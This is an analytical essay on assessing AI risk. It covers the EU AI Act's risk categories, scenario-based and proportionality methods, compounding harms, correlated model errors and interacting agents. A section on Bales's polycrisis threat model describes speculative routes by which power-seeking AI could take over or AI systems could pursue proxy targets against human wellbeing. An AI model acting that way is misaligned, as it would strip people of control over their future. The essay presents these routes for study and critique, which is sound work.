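The EU's AI Act divides AI systems into four risk categories. Systems that pose an "unacceptable" risk are illegal. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers (the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name) must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. For limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, the main duty is to tell people they are dealing with AI. Everything else is minimal risk. A system's category depends largely on what it is for. Annex III lists high-risk uses in fields such as education, employment, law enforcement and migration.

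Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) object in *AI Risk Assessment* that classifying systems by field of use misjudges particular deployments, because the field doesn't show whom a system reaches, how easily they are harmed or what safeguards already exist. Suppose two colleges use the same program to rank applicants. One admits nearly everyone, and a teacher rereads every rejected application. The other is the only college in its region, rejects four applicants out of five and hears no appeals. The Act puts both uses in the same high-risk category. A companion chatbot would normally fall into the limited-risk category, even if a lonely widower talks to it every evening and becomes deeply attached to it.

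Novelli and colleagues want to keep the four categories but apply them to scenarios, so that the same program could be high-risk at one college and limited-risk at the other. They expect this to avoid rules that are too strict for some deployments and too soft for others. They worked from drafts of the Act, and lawmakers later changed some of the provisions they discuss.

### From drivers to a scenario

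The method starts from the climate framework of Simpson and colleagues, which has four components and three kinds of interaction. The main example is a program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The assessor first lists the drivers of each component.

| Component | Drivers |
|---|---|
| Hazard | An opaque model, unreliable predictions, outdated or incomplete training data |
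| Exposure | Defendants, and legal principles such as equality and the right to a defence |
| Vulnerability | Ethnicity, poverty, little education, and judges and lawyers who don't understand the program |
| Response | Standards for data, human oversight, rules against using postcodes and other stand-ins for ethnicity |

The assessor then looks for interactions. Poor data may lead the program to overestimate the risk of reoffending for some ethnic groups, and an opaque model makes this hard to notice. Together the two drivers can produce lasting discrimination, so their interaction is a compound one. If lawyers could see how the program reached its predictions, they would have a better chance of correcting the bias, and the same data would do less harm. Drivers of different components also interact, since biased predictions do more damage to people who already face discrimination.

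Risks from outside the system also matter. If a wrong prediction keeps someone in prison too long, it may be unclear whether the developer or the court is liable, and the threat of lawsuits may discourage investment in AI. Novelli and colleagues give a similar example from medicine, in which a program misdiagnoses skin cancer and outdated liability law doesn't settle who is responsible. They first call this interaction aggregate but then describe it as compound, which seems the better label because unclear liability doesn't harm the patient unless there is a misdiagnosis.

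They also include *ancillary* risks, which regulation itself creates. A ban on the program would remove its benefits, for example, and whatever replaced it might be worse. It is reasonable to consider these risks, but Novelli and colleagues add them to the system's overall risk. The more harm a ban would do, the riskier the system could then look, and the stronger the case for banning it could seem. These risks fit better in the second stage of the method, which compares them with the benefits.

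To finish the scenario, the assessor estimates the harm's likelihood from the drivers of hazard and response, and its severity from hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A risk matrix with five levels of likelihood and five of severity then gives one of the Act's four categories. Novelli and colleagues don't provide a rule for turning a list of drivers into a likelihood or a severity, so two assessors could agree on every driver and still choose different cells in the matrix.

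The matrix also classes a major harm with a likelihood below 20 per cent as a limited risk, the same category as a negligible harm that is almost certain. This is surprising, because a 15 per cent chance of a major harm is alarming by the standards of most safety engineering. Novelli and colleagues accept that others might assign some cells differently.

### The proportionality test

The second stage checks whether the category's restrictions are proportionate. Novelli and colleagues compare the Act to a principle from British safety law, which requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. It is hard to decide what counts as grossly disproportionate when rights are at stake, because rights have no market price.

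For this they turn to the legal theorist Robert Alexy, whose test for conflicts between constitutional principles has three steps. A measure is *suitable* if it promotes at least one of the principles. It is *necessary* if no equally suitable measure would interfere less with the other principle. It is *proportionate in the narrow sense* if the importance of what it protects justifies the interference. Novelli and colleagues put the last step into numbers with a simplified version of Alexy's weight formula:

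$$W_{x,y} = \frac{I_x \times W_x}{C_y \times W_y}$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $x$ is a value that the AI system serves, such as public safety, and $y$ is a competing value that it endangers, such as privacy.
- $I_x$ is how strongly the restrictions of a risk category interfere with $x$.
- $C_y$ is how important it is to protect $y$ in this scenario. The drivers from the first stage enter the formula here.
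- $W_x$ and $W_y$ are the abstract weights of the two values, or how important they are in general.
- $W_{x,y}$ is the result, the concrete weight of $x$ compared with $y$.

For $I_x$, a category scores 1 if it is minimal, 2 if limited, 4 if high and 16 if unacceptable. The other three quantities use the same four numbers, from 1 for light to 16 for major. A result above 1 means the restrictions do more harm in terms of $x$ than good in terms of $y$. Novelli and colleagues tolerate results up to 4, in keeping with the idea that only a gross disproportion is unacceptable. The category is too strict for the scenario if the result is above 4, and too soft if it is below 1.

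In their worked case, the program for predicting reoffending serves safety, which has an abstract weight of 4. The competing value is criminal culpability, the principle that courts punish people only for what they are personally to blame for. It gets an abstract weight of 4, and protecting it in this scenario also scores 4. They assume that the first stage has put the program in the unacceptable category, where the draft had put it. With an interference of 16, the result is

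$$\frac{16 \times 4}{4 \times 4} = 4$$

which is just inside the accepted range, so they conclude that the category is appropriate. (They describe the 16 as the interference of the *high-risk* category, but on their own scale that would be 4. The calculation makes sense only if 16 stands for a ban.)

They don't calculate the result for the other categories, which is an important omission. The last column of this table shows the results if culpability has an abstract weight of 2 instead of 4.

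| Category | Interference | Result, culpability weighted 4 | Result, culpability weighted 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| High | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Limited | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Minimal | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

With the original numbers, both a ban and the high-risk category pass the formula's test, so the formula can't settle whether the program should be illegal or merely regulated, which is the most important question about it. Alexy's necessity step might settle it, since high-risk status would be preferable if it protected defendants as well as a ban would, but the worked case skips that step.

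Novelli and colleagues point out that lowering the weight of culpability by one step makes the ban fail. It also makes the limited category pass. A single judgement about how much a legal principle matters can therefore decide whether a product is allowed on the market. Alexy's full formula also includes the reliability of each side's premises. Novelli and colleagues leave this out for simplicity, although in AI the evidence is often the weakest part of the argument.

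### What the final Act takes into account

Novelli and colleagues saw a draft in which high-risk status also depended on whether a system posed a "significant risk", and they complained that there was no method for judging this. In the final Act, Article 6(3) exempts a system with an Annex III use if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The exemption applies only in four situations:

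- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate files.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

These conditions depend on the system's part in a decision, not on how many people the decision affects or how vulnerable they are, so the program that ranks applicants would probably be high-risk at both colleges. A system that profiles people can never use the exemption, so most programs that predict reoffending would not qualify for it. In May 2026, the European Commission published for consultation its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which are intended to help providers classify their systems.

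The final Act draws finer distinctions between crime-prediction systems than the draft did. It bans systems that predict whether someone will commit an offence solely from profiling or personality traits, and classifies other systems that the police use to assess the risk of reoffending as high-risk. Lawmakers based this distinction on how a system reaches its prediction, which is a driver of hazard. So the Act sometimes distinguishes between systems in the same field, though by a fixed rule and not case by case.

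Exposure and vulnerability are much more prominent in the European Union's *Article 7*, which allows the European Commission to add uses to Annex III. A new use must fall within one of the existing fields, and its risk must be at least equivalent to that of the uses already listed. To judge this, the Commission has to consider, among other things:

- how widely people use the system or are likely to use it, and how many the harm could affect (exposure)
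- whether people depend on the outcome because they can't reasonably opt out, and whether age, poverty or a lack of knowledge or power puts them in a vulnerable position (vulnerability)
- whether the outcome can be corrected or reversed, and whether existing law already offers protection and redress (response).

The Commission must also consider the system's likely benefits. These criteria are close to the components that Novelli and colleagues wanted, but the Commission applies them to decide which uses belong in Annex III, not to classify a particular college's program. The final test covers only health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas the draft they quote also mentioned the environment, democracy and the rule of law.

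Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to identify and reduce the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. They also have to consider whether a system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information. For example, a college's lack of an appeals office may be a serious problem, but the provider can't do much about it.

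That problem is more likely to come up under Article 27, which requires public bodies and some private organizations to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. They must describe how they will use the system and how often, which groups it will affect, what harm those groups might suffer, who will oversee it and how people can complain. An organization that does this properly will cover most of the four components for its own deployment, but the assessment won't change the system's category.

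The Act addresses interactions between risks mainly in its rules on general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Training computation is at best a rough indicator of the hazard. The accompanying recital, which explains lawmakers' reasoning, also takes exposure into account, because it states that systemic risk increases with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, has proposed a way to measure reach for use as one criterion among others.

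The European Commission's *Recital 110* page also mentions the risk that one event "could lead to a chain reaction" affecting a whole city, field of activity or community. Climate researchers would call this a cascading interaction. But a recital helps people interpret the law and doesn't create duties by itself. These provisions also apply to the most capable general-purpose models, not to a program that ranks applicants.

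Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems haven't started yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the Act so that they apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. No enforcement record therefore exists to show how often the categories are wrong about real deployments. The complaint of Novelli and colleagues is still plausible for systems like the one at the two colleges, but nobody knows how common such cases are.

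### Can rights have scores?

One objection to the proportionality test is that violations of rights can't be measured in degrees. A court either violated a defendant's right to a fair trial or it didn't, and it would be strange to score the violation as a 4. Novelli and colleagues reply that they use numbers mainly for clarity, and that an assessor could rank the same considerations without them. They add that the EU's Court of Justice already balances rights with a broadly similar test.

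This is a good defence of balancing, since judges do treat some interferences with a right as more serious than others, but it is a weaker defence of the formula. The scores are ordinal, so multiplying and dividing them raises the same problem as multiplying the ratings in failure mode and effects analysis. For instance, the scale jumps from 4 to 16 at the top, and if a ban scored 8 instead of 16, the result in the worked case would fall from 4 to 2 without any change in the facts.

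Novelli and colleagues also seem to hold two incompatible positions. They accept that nobody can fix compulsory numerical values for rights in advance and that attempts to rank the EU's fundamental rights have failed, yet they suggest that the Commission could set the abstract weights of the principles when it implements the Act. To do that, the Commission would have to produce the kind of hierarchy that Novelli and colleagues say has so far proved impossible. If it didn't set common weights, national authorities could reach opposite conclusions about the same program.

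### Certainty and self-assessment

Case-by-case assessment also makes it harder for companies to know which rules apply to them. A provider has to choose its training data and write its documentation before it knows every customer. If the program were high-risk at some colleges and limited-risk at others, the provider would probably have to prepare for the stricter category anyway and lose much of the promised saving.

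Novelli and colleagues concede that their method might discourage investment at first. They suggest that the EU could publish the main drivers for each field, that software could automate part of the work, and that a few organizations could try the method first. In the long run, they expect more accurate categories to reduce compliance costs by more than the assessments add, but they don't estimate either amount.

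They also recognize that countries might apply the Act differently, and answer that the Commission would supervise the assessments and the Court of Justice would make the final decision. They consider scenario-based categories the least practicable of their three proposals. The other two are to use the method to judge whether a system's risk is significant, and to use it in companies' own risk management. Uncertainty about the rules matters less for companies' risk management, because the company is looking for ways to make its product safer and the product's legal category stays the same.

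The incentives are worst when a company's own assessment decides which rules it must follow. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* calls this danger "risk hacking," where providers and deployers (the organizations that use a system) quantify risks in a way that puts a system into too low a category. The weight formula would make this easy. In the worked case, a company that wanted to escape a ban would only have to argue that culpability should get a 2 instead of a 4, which would be hard to disprove.

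Novelli and colleagues would limit companies' freedom by having EU institutions set the drivers and weights. The draft they discuss also required companies to inform the authorities and the affected groups. Under the final Act, a provider that claims the Article 6(3) exemption must document its reasons, and a national authority can ask to see them and overrule the provider. The exemption's four conditions are cruder than a score, but an official can check fairly easily whether, for example, a program only finds duplicate files.

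### From weights to rankings

Two of the original researchers, Rotolo and Novelli, later helped develop a version that relies less on scores. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) keeps the four components but replaces the weight formula with rankings of rights. The assessor describes each way of using a system, notes which rights that use promotes or demotes, and ranks those rights for that situation. The conclusions are *defeasible*, meaning new information can overturn them. For example, the police might justify facial recognition by its benefits to public safety, but evidence that it misidentifies minorities could defeat that justification.

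The details of how AI is used matter a great deal in this approach, because the field alone is a poor guide to risk. In one example, a university uses AI to help award scholarships. The system promotes privacy if the university asks students for consent and stores little data. If the university doesn't ask for consent, the system demotes privacy, but it may promote social assistance by choosing students with low incomes, or merit by choosing those with the best academic records. The effects on these values differ even though the field and the purpose are the same in each case.

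Ferrigno and colleagues use numbers again to compare whole systems. A right in position $x$ on a list of $y$ rights counts for $y/x$ points. The assessor adds the points for the rights that prevail and subtracts the points for those that the system demotes. In another of their examples, developers train an AI system on patients' data without consent during a deadly pandemic. Privacy ranks first and public health second. Public health prevails in this emergency and adds $2/2 = 1$ point, while the loss of privacy subtracts $2/1 = 2$, so the total is −1.

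The score gives the top-ranked right 2 points on a list of two but 5 on a list of five, so an assessor can make a violation look worse by adding less important rights to the bottom of the list. It also leaves out how likely each effect is and how many people it would reach. Someone who wanted to estimate risk, rather than check whether a design respects the right priorities, would have to add both back. Ferrigno and colleagues present their work as a conceptual foundation and leave a complete formal model and a practical tool for later.

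### A model built from news reports

Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues (2026), in *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis*, try to supply the practical tool they find missing from Novelli's work. They take reports of AI incidents from an OECD archive and have a language model extract the system involved, its purpose, the hazard, the exposure and the vulnerability. They chose the model by testing three small ones on 100 hand-labelled reports. A program then links the extracted terms and calculates how often they occur together. A user can ask, for example, which hazards occur with a particular kind of system, or trace a hazard to its drivers.

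A third of the facial recognition cases fall in the unacceptable category, a third in the minimal category, and a sixth each in the high and limited categories. This supports the idea that a technology can carry very different risks in different uses. But these are shares of news reports, not probabilities of harm, and journalists are more likely to write about a wrongful arrest than about a phone that unlocks correctly. As few as six cases could also produce these fractions.

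The prototype is more useful for exploring what has gone wrong than for estimating how often it will happen. It also doesn't treat response as a separate component, so an assessor couldn't use it to compare the college that rereads rejected applications with the one that doesn't. Fumagalli and colleagues acknowledge that unreliable or biased news sources could distort the results, and they want to add expert reports and test larger language models.

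None of these three papers reports that a regulator or company has used the model to classify a real system. The assessments that Article 27 requires would be a reasonable place to start, because the organizations doing them will have to collect much of the information anyway. Two teams could assess the same deployment independently to see whether listing the drivers leads them to similar conclusions.

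## Assessing several AI risks together

Assessing several AI risks together can mean two different tasks. A hospital may want to know how the faults of an AI-controlled insulin pump combine with its patients' habits and other illnesses. A government may want to know what would happen if AI-written disinformation, unemployment and cyberattacks all hit the country within a few years. The hospital can list most of the parts involved and observe how they affect each other, but the government has far more to consider, and some of the events it worries about have never happened.

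### One device and its surroundings

Viola Schiaffonati, who helped apply the disaster researchers' components to AI in 2024, discussed problems like the hospital's in a lecture at TU Wien, a technical university in Vienna, on 5 May 2026. According to CAIML's announcement of the lecture, *AI-related Risks* (2026), AI risks may emerge from a combination of risks, some from the elements of the AI system and some from the context in which people use it.

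The slides, joint work by Zanotti and colleagues, treat an AI system as part of a *socio-technical system*, which also includes the people who build and use it and the institutions and rules around it. For example, a self-driving car's software may systematically misclassify what its sensors detect, a pedestrian may behave recklessly, and there may be no regulation covering either. Other risks appear only when many such cars share a city. To interact, the cars collect large amounts of data about their passengers and surroundings, which threatens privacy even if every car drives perfectly. Collecting more data may make traffic safer but reduce passengers' privacy, so calculating a single figure for the total risk requires deciding how much privacy is worth.

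Zanotti and colleagues borrow from Gill and Malamud's work on natural hazards to describe how one hazard affects another. A glucose monitor that misjudges a patient's blood sugar *triggers* a second hazard if the pump then gives the wrong dose. A doctor who relies too much on a diagnostic program *raises the probability* that its error will lead to a wrong diagnosis. A wrong treatment may *catalyse* a disease by speeding it up. A power cut that stops a hospital from using its AI tools would *impede* their mistakes.

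All of these links are between hazards. A longer version of the pump example illustrates multi-risk, because the patient's vulnerability changes too. The pump's software has learned how one patient's blood sugar normally rises and falls. The patient then develops another illness, still without symptoms, that alters this pattern. The software starts to give wrong doses, which speed up the complications of diabetes. Meanwhile, the patient and the doctor have come to trust the pump and check it less often, so each wrong dose is more likely to do harm.

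Some invented figures show how much an assessor could miss. Suppose 10,000 people use the pump, and in a year it gives 1 per cent of them a dangerous dose. Patients who check their own blood sugar catch 90 per cent of these mistakes in time, while patients who trust the pump catch only 50 per cent. Suppose also that 2 per cent of users develop a new illness and the pump gives half of them a dangerous dose.

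| Patients harmed in a year | Patients check the pump | Patients trust the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody develops a new illness | 10 | 50 |
| 2 per cent develop a new illness | 20 | 99 |

The new illnesses alone add 10 cases and misplaced trust alone adds 40, so an assessor who studied them separately and added both to the baseline of 10 would expect 60. The true figure is 99, because trust makes every wrong dose more harmful, including those caused by a new illness. If the hospital could fix only one problem, it should persuade patients to check again, which would prevent 79 cases, rather than train the software to handle new illnesses, which would prevent 49.

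The lecture offers vocabulary and examples, but an assessor still has to find the figures and a rule for combining them. The vocabulary also leaves open where to count some factors. Overreliance raises the probability of a hazard in the diagnosis example and the patient's vulnerability in the pump example. Either is reasonable, but an assessor who used both would count it twice. The slides state that different hazards and risks are almost always connected. If AI hazards resemble natural ones, that can't be true of every pair, because Gill and Malamud found possible interactions in only about a fifth of the combinations of natural hazards they examined.

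### Feedback between people and algorithms

Some interactions take a long time to become apparent. Complexity Science Hub's *Experts Urge Complex Systems Approach to Assess AI Risks* presents research by Kondor, Hafez and colleagues, who want assessors to study AI and society as one system in which each changes the other.

In one simulation of a social network of 2,000 people, 30 per cent belonged to a minority, and people mostly had links to their own group. In each round, the program replaced five random links with new ones, which were more likely to go to people who already ranked highly, and then recalculated the ranking. The minority made up 23.4 per cent of the top tenth at the start. After 60 rounds, its share averaged 21.8 per cent over ten runs. The minority's small disadvantage grew because each ranking influenced the links that determined the next one.

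Karimi, one of the researchers, says that long-term risks "can escalate exponentially over time". The simulation is weak evidence for this, because the minority lost only 1.6 percentage points. It also used an artificial network, so it shows that the mechanism can work but not how strong it is on a real platform.

Their other case is an algorithm the UK used to grade school exams during the Covid-19 pandemic. It gave 40 per cent of students lower marks than they could reasonably have expected, and students from disadvantaged communities suffered most. Its designers had worried about grade inflation and the pressure this would put on universities, while teachers worried about what an undeserved low grade would do to a student's later life. The designers had left out one of the most important risks, so the assessment was flawed before any risks could be combined. Kondor and colleagues recommend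 small mixed groups of experts and laypeople, which might have caught the omission.

### The polycrisis argument

For a whole society, the most explicit argument that interactions matter comes from Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. Bales is a philosopher at Oxford, and a threat model is a systematic account of one way in which AI could lead to catastrophe. By catastrophe he means an existential one. His argument has three premises:

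1. AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm (HARMS).
2. Because these harms interact, together they will be much worse than the sum of what each would do in isolation (INTERACTION).
3. The resulting harm will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe (CATASTROPHE).

Bales starts from a world much like today's. No single government or company dominates it, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent pursues its goals without limit. These assumptions exclude a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, which is the focus of much writing on AI catastrophe. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) draws a similar contrast between "decisive" risks, which arrive in one sudden event, and "accumulative" ones, which build up gradually. Bales sees her work as complementing his because she relies on systems analysis and an openly speculative story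 about the year 2040.

HARMS is the easiest premise to accept. Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, biological and other weapons, accidents, unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power, and the premise doesn't require all of them to happen. For a sense of scale, he notes that the WannaCry cyberattack, which didn't require AI, cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. In the paper, which he finished in February 2025, he described language models' hacking abilities as rudimentary. Those abilities have improved a great deal since, which strengthens the premise.

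For INTERACTION, he could have gone through the harms in pairs. Cyberattacks might spread the knowledge needed to make weapons, for example. He prefers a more general mechanism, in which some harms weaken society's capacity to deal with all the others. He describes four ways this could happen:

- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which weakens the state.
- Repeated attacks and accidents use up money, staff and attention, as Covid did in Britain's hospitals.
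- Rich people can buy protection from many of these harms, so those with the most power have less reason to act.
- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong and what to do about it.

These harms damage what climate research calls the response component, which many risks share. One weakened government can therefore worsen many risks at once, which makes the argument stronger than a list of pairs would be.

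### How much worse is "much worse"?

The weak point is the word "much" in the second premise. The four mechanisms are reasons to think that harms make each other worse, but they don't show by how much. A simple model helps. Let $S$ be the sum of the harms that the factors would do in isolation. Suppose each unit of harm causes another $a$ units by weakening society's response, and that this extra harm has the same effect in turn. If $a$ is less than 1, the total is

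$$T = S\,(1 + a + a^2 + \ldots) = \frac{S}{1-a}$$

With $a = 0.1$, the total is 11 per cent above the simple sum. With $a = 0.5$ it is double the sum, and with $a = 0.9$ it is ten times the sum. If $a$ is 1 or more, the harm keeps growing until something outside the model stops it. Bales says that feedback loops are most worrying when the effect shrinks slowly or not at all from one cycle to the next, which corresponds to $a$ near or above 1.

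In this model, $a$ is also the share of all harm that results from other harm, which Hochrainer-Stigler and colleagues use to measure dependency in disasters. In the example of firms closed by a flood, the share was 75 per cent, which makes the total harm four times the direct damage. INTERACTION is therefore a claim about a quantity that researchers could in principle estimate, although society is much harder to measure than a group of firms. They can't estimate it from the Delphi study of 272 experts, because the experts rated each risk separately.

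Some interactions also make things better. Bales mentions in a footnote that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation, which would then reduce other harms. AI could also help governments work better. He leaves these effects aside because he wants to understand a scenario in which things go badly wrong, where he expects harmful interactions to dominate. NASA engineers similarly study how a mission could fail without claiming that it will. This is a reasonable way to describe a possible disaster, but it assumes much of INTERACTION. If the helpful effects were nearly as strong as the harmful ones, $a$ would be close to zero and a list of separate harms would be an adequate guide. Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study further, and his argument supports that claim but not any particular probability.

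He also tentatively suggests that society should protect its capacity to think and cooperate. Whether this is better than reducing the separate harms again depends on $a$. Halving all the direct harms always halves the total. Halving $a$ reduces the total by a third if $a$ starts at 0.5, and by about 82 per cent if it starts at 0.9. The two approaches are equally effective when $a$ is two thirds. If both cost the same, a government that thinks interactions are moderate should therefore put more of its effort into reducing the separate harms.

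### From crisis to permanent loss

Even very large total harm is not an existential catastrophe if people can recover from it. Bales describes three ways a permanent loss could happen and calls all of them speculative.

In the first scenario, a few people, companies or countries capture most of the benefits of AI and use surveillance and automated armies to keep their power. In the second, competition pushes organizations to hand more and more decisions to AI systems. These systems might pursue measurable targets, such as economic output, at the expense of the human wellbeing that the targets stand for. In the third, power-seeking AI takes over. Bales thinks this would be easier in a society that had already given AI systems a lot of power and had lost much of its ability to notice danger and coordinate.

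These premises are in some tension, because harms interact when governments become weak, but the first route ends with a few extremely strong governments or companies. Bales answers that some states could weaken while others grow stronger, or that weak states could fall to coups whose leaders then build strong ones. Both are possible, but they add conditions to the path to catastrophe, which makes it less likely.

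In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist on a separate argument for each step of such a path. Showing that AI could cause a severe crisis does not show that the crisis would spread across the world, that attempts to stop it would fail, or that people could never rebuild. They also distinguish three outcomes that writers often treat as one: human extinction, a collapse from which civilization can't recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Bales's first two routes mainly concern the third. People could survive and still lose that influence, so evidence that some would live through almost any disaster is a weak objection to his argument. It is harder to explain why nobody would ever regain control.

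### Models that make the same mistakes

Failures with a common cause are a kind of interaction that is much easier to measure. If hospitals, banks and employers use AI models that make the same mistakes, many of them can fail at once. Researchers call reliance on the same or similar algorithms *algorithmic monoculture*. Buying models from different companies reduces this risk only if the models make different mistakes.

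In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this with two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the other, Helm, from Stanford University. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random |
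|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Pairs of models agreed more if they came from the same company, were similar in size or had the same basic architecture. But accurate models also tended to share their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In one case on Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. A hospital that buys its second model from another supplier therefore can't assume that the two models' errors will be independent.

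Shared errors also distort tests of AI systems. Developers often use one language model as a judge to grade the answers of others. When Kim and colleagues tried this, each judge overestimated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It underestimated more accurate models. A developer relying on such a judge could therefore consider a weak model safer than it is. Checking a sample of the judge's grades against correct answers would reveal the error.

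They also simulated a job market, using language models' ratings of real CVs. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers ranked them at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer picked one of the models at random, about 20 per cent got none. If all employers used the same model, 75 per cent would get none, since the same quarter would get every interview.

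These figures do not measure unfairness by themselves, because twenty perfectly accurate employers would also agree on the best quarter of applicants and reject everyone else. The concern is with people whom all the employers reject because of the same mistake, so the rejection rate has to be compared with how well the applicants fit the job. Monoculture may also help some applicants. According to a theoretical study by Peng and Garg, which Kim and colleagues discuss, roughly the same number of people get jobs with or without monoculture, but under monoculture those who receive offers have more choice about where to work.

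### Similar models or hard questions?

Nikhil Garg, who worked on that study, later co-wrote *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which questions how to interpret such results. The three researchers argue that nobody can say whether models agree too much without first deciding how much agreement to expect from independent models.

The random choice in the table is a rather low standard, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong answers, and a model that gets it wrong picks the most tempting one three quarters of the time and each of the others an eighth of the time. Two models that erred independently would then agree in

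$$0.75^2 + 0.125^2 + 0.125^2 \approx 0.59$$

or 59 per cent of cases, almost exactly the average that Kim and colleagues found on Helm.

Jo and colleagues therefore reanalysed the leaderboards with a method from educational testing that assigns each model an ability score and each answer option a difficulty score. Much of the unexplained agreement disappeared, and for some pairs the correlation became slightly negative. This suggests that the models mostly fail together because the same questions are hard for them.

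But researchers can't observe difficulty directly. They infer it from how many models fail, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it will look hard. To show this, Jo and colleagues trained 57 models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty of them were random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees. When the analysis included only the random forests, they hardly seemed correlated. Their similarity showed up when the analysis also included other types of model, which tended to fail on different cases. Monoculture is therefore hardest to detect when all the models being compared have the same weaknesses. Jo and colleagues can't say which explanation is right for Helm. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible model of independence can account for any pattern of agreement, so better statistics alone won't show which is right.

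For a hospital, much of this dispute is beside the point. Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of 10,000 medical questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 400. Now suppose that 8,000 of the questions are easy, and each model gets 95 per cent of them right, while the other 2,000 are hard and each model gets only 20 per cent right. Their overall accuracy is still 80 per cent, but both are now wrong on

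$$8{,}000 \times 0.05^2 + 2{,}000 \times 0.8^2 = 1{,}300$$

questions. If one model checks the other, and they give the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those cases, 780 errors go unnoticed. With independent errors and a random choice among three wrong answers, the figure would be only 133. The hospital faces the 780 errors whether their cause is similar training or hard questions.

The remedy does depend on the cause. If the models share a blind spot, a different kind of model may help, and it can be just as accurate. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that equally accurate models can give conflicting predictions about the same person. If the questions are hard for every available model, adding another won't help, and the hospital should send those cases to a specialist.

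The example also shows why the 60 per cent from Helm is unsuitable as the beta factor, the share of failures with a common cause. The figure applies only to cases where two models are both wrong and doesn't measure how often that happens. A hospital would have to measure that frequency on its own cases.

Forecasting results are similarly hard to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports high correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, among the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes are now known. But the answers to some questions may have been in the training data. The measure also overstates agreement, because each error is the predicted probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters always said 50 per cent, their errors would have a correlation of 1 even if they had never considered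 any of the questions.

### Agents, coworkers and barriers

Multiple-choice tests don't show what happens when AI systems act on each other's output, or when people change how they work because of AI. Two recent papers map these interactions. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) covers AI agents, which are programs that act with some independence. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) covers people who work with AI. Sienicki and Sienicki ask more broadly which barriers would have to fail before a local problem became a global one.

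| | What interacts | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darius and colleagues | AI agents | Trading agents act alike and make electricity prices unstable | Earlier literature and invented scenarios |
| Ahmed and colleagues | People and the AI they work with | Long explanations overload doctors, who then accept wrong answers | Research from several professions, joined in a conceptual model |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Failures and the barriers against them | Institutions depend on the same AI model and fail together | Conceptual analysis without probabilities |

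Darius and colleagues at the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS in Berlin study harms that nobody could predict by examining one agent at a time. They imagine an electricity grid in which agents trade power, and find several ways it could go wrong. For instance, agents might follow each other like a herd, or keep prices high without explicitly agreeing to. In a second scenario, about social welfare, the agents' interactions lead to an implicit scoring of citizens.

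To see how herding could work, suppose 100,000 homes have batteries, and an agent in each home starts charging whenever the price of electricity drops below a certain level. One battery drawing 5 kilowatts makes no difference to the grid, but all of them together draw 500 megawatts, about as much as a medium-sized power station produces. The sudden demand pushes the price up, so the agents all stop, and the price falls again. The low price is a common cause, and the agents' reaction to it creates a feedback loop. Every agent works as its designer intended, so testing them one by one would not reveal the problem. A random delay before each battery starts charging could solve much of it.

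Ahmed and colleagues follow the work of people and AI through four stages: dividing up tasks, working together, giving feedback, and long-term use. They find six kinds of risk that recur across professions, including misplaced trust, mental overload, unclear responsibility and the loss of skills. One risk can lead to another. For example, a hospital might leave it unclear whether the doctor or the program has the final say. The doctor then has to check a stream of suggestions and warnings, gets tired and begins to accept them without much thought. After a few years, she may no longer be able to spot the program's mistakes even when she tries.

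A remedy for one of these risks can worsen another. For example, developers add explanations to a program so that doctors can judge when to trust it. But detailed explanations take effort to read, and an overloaded doctor may respond by trusting the program more. A hospital that tested only whether the explanations made the program more transparent would miss this effect.

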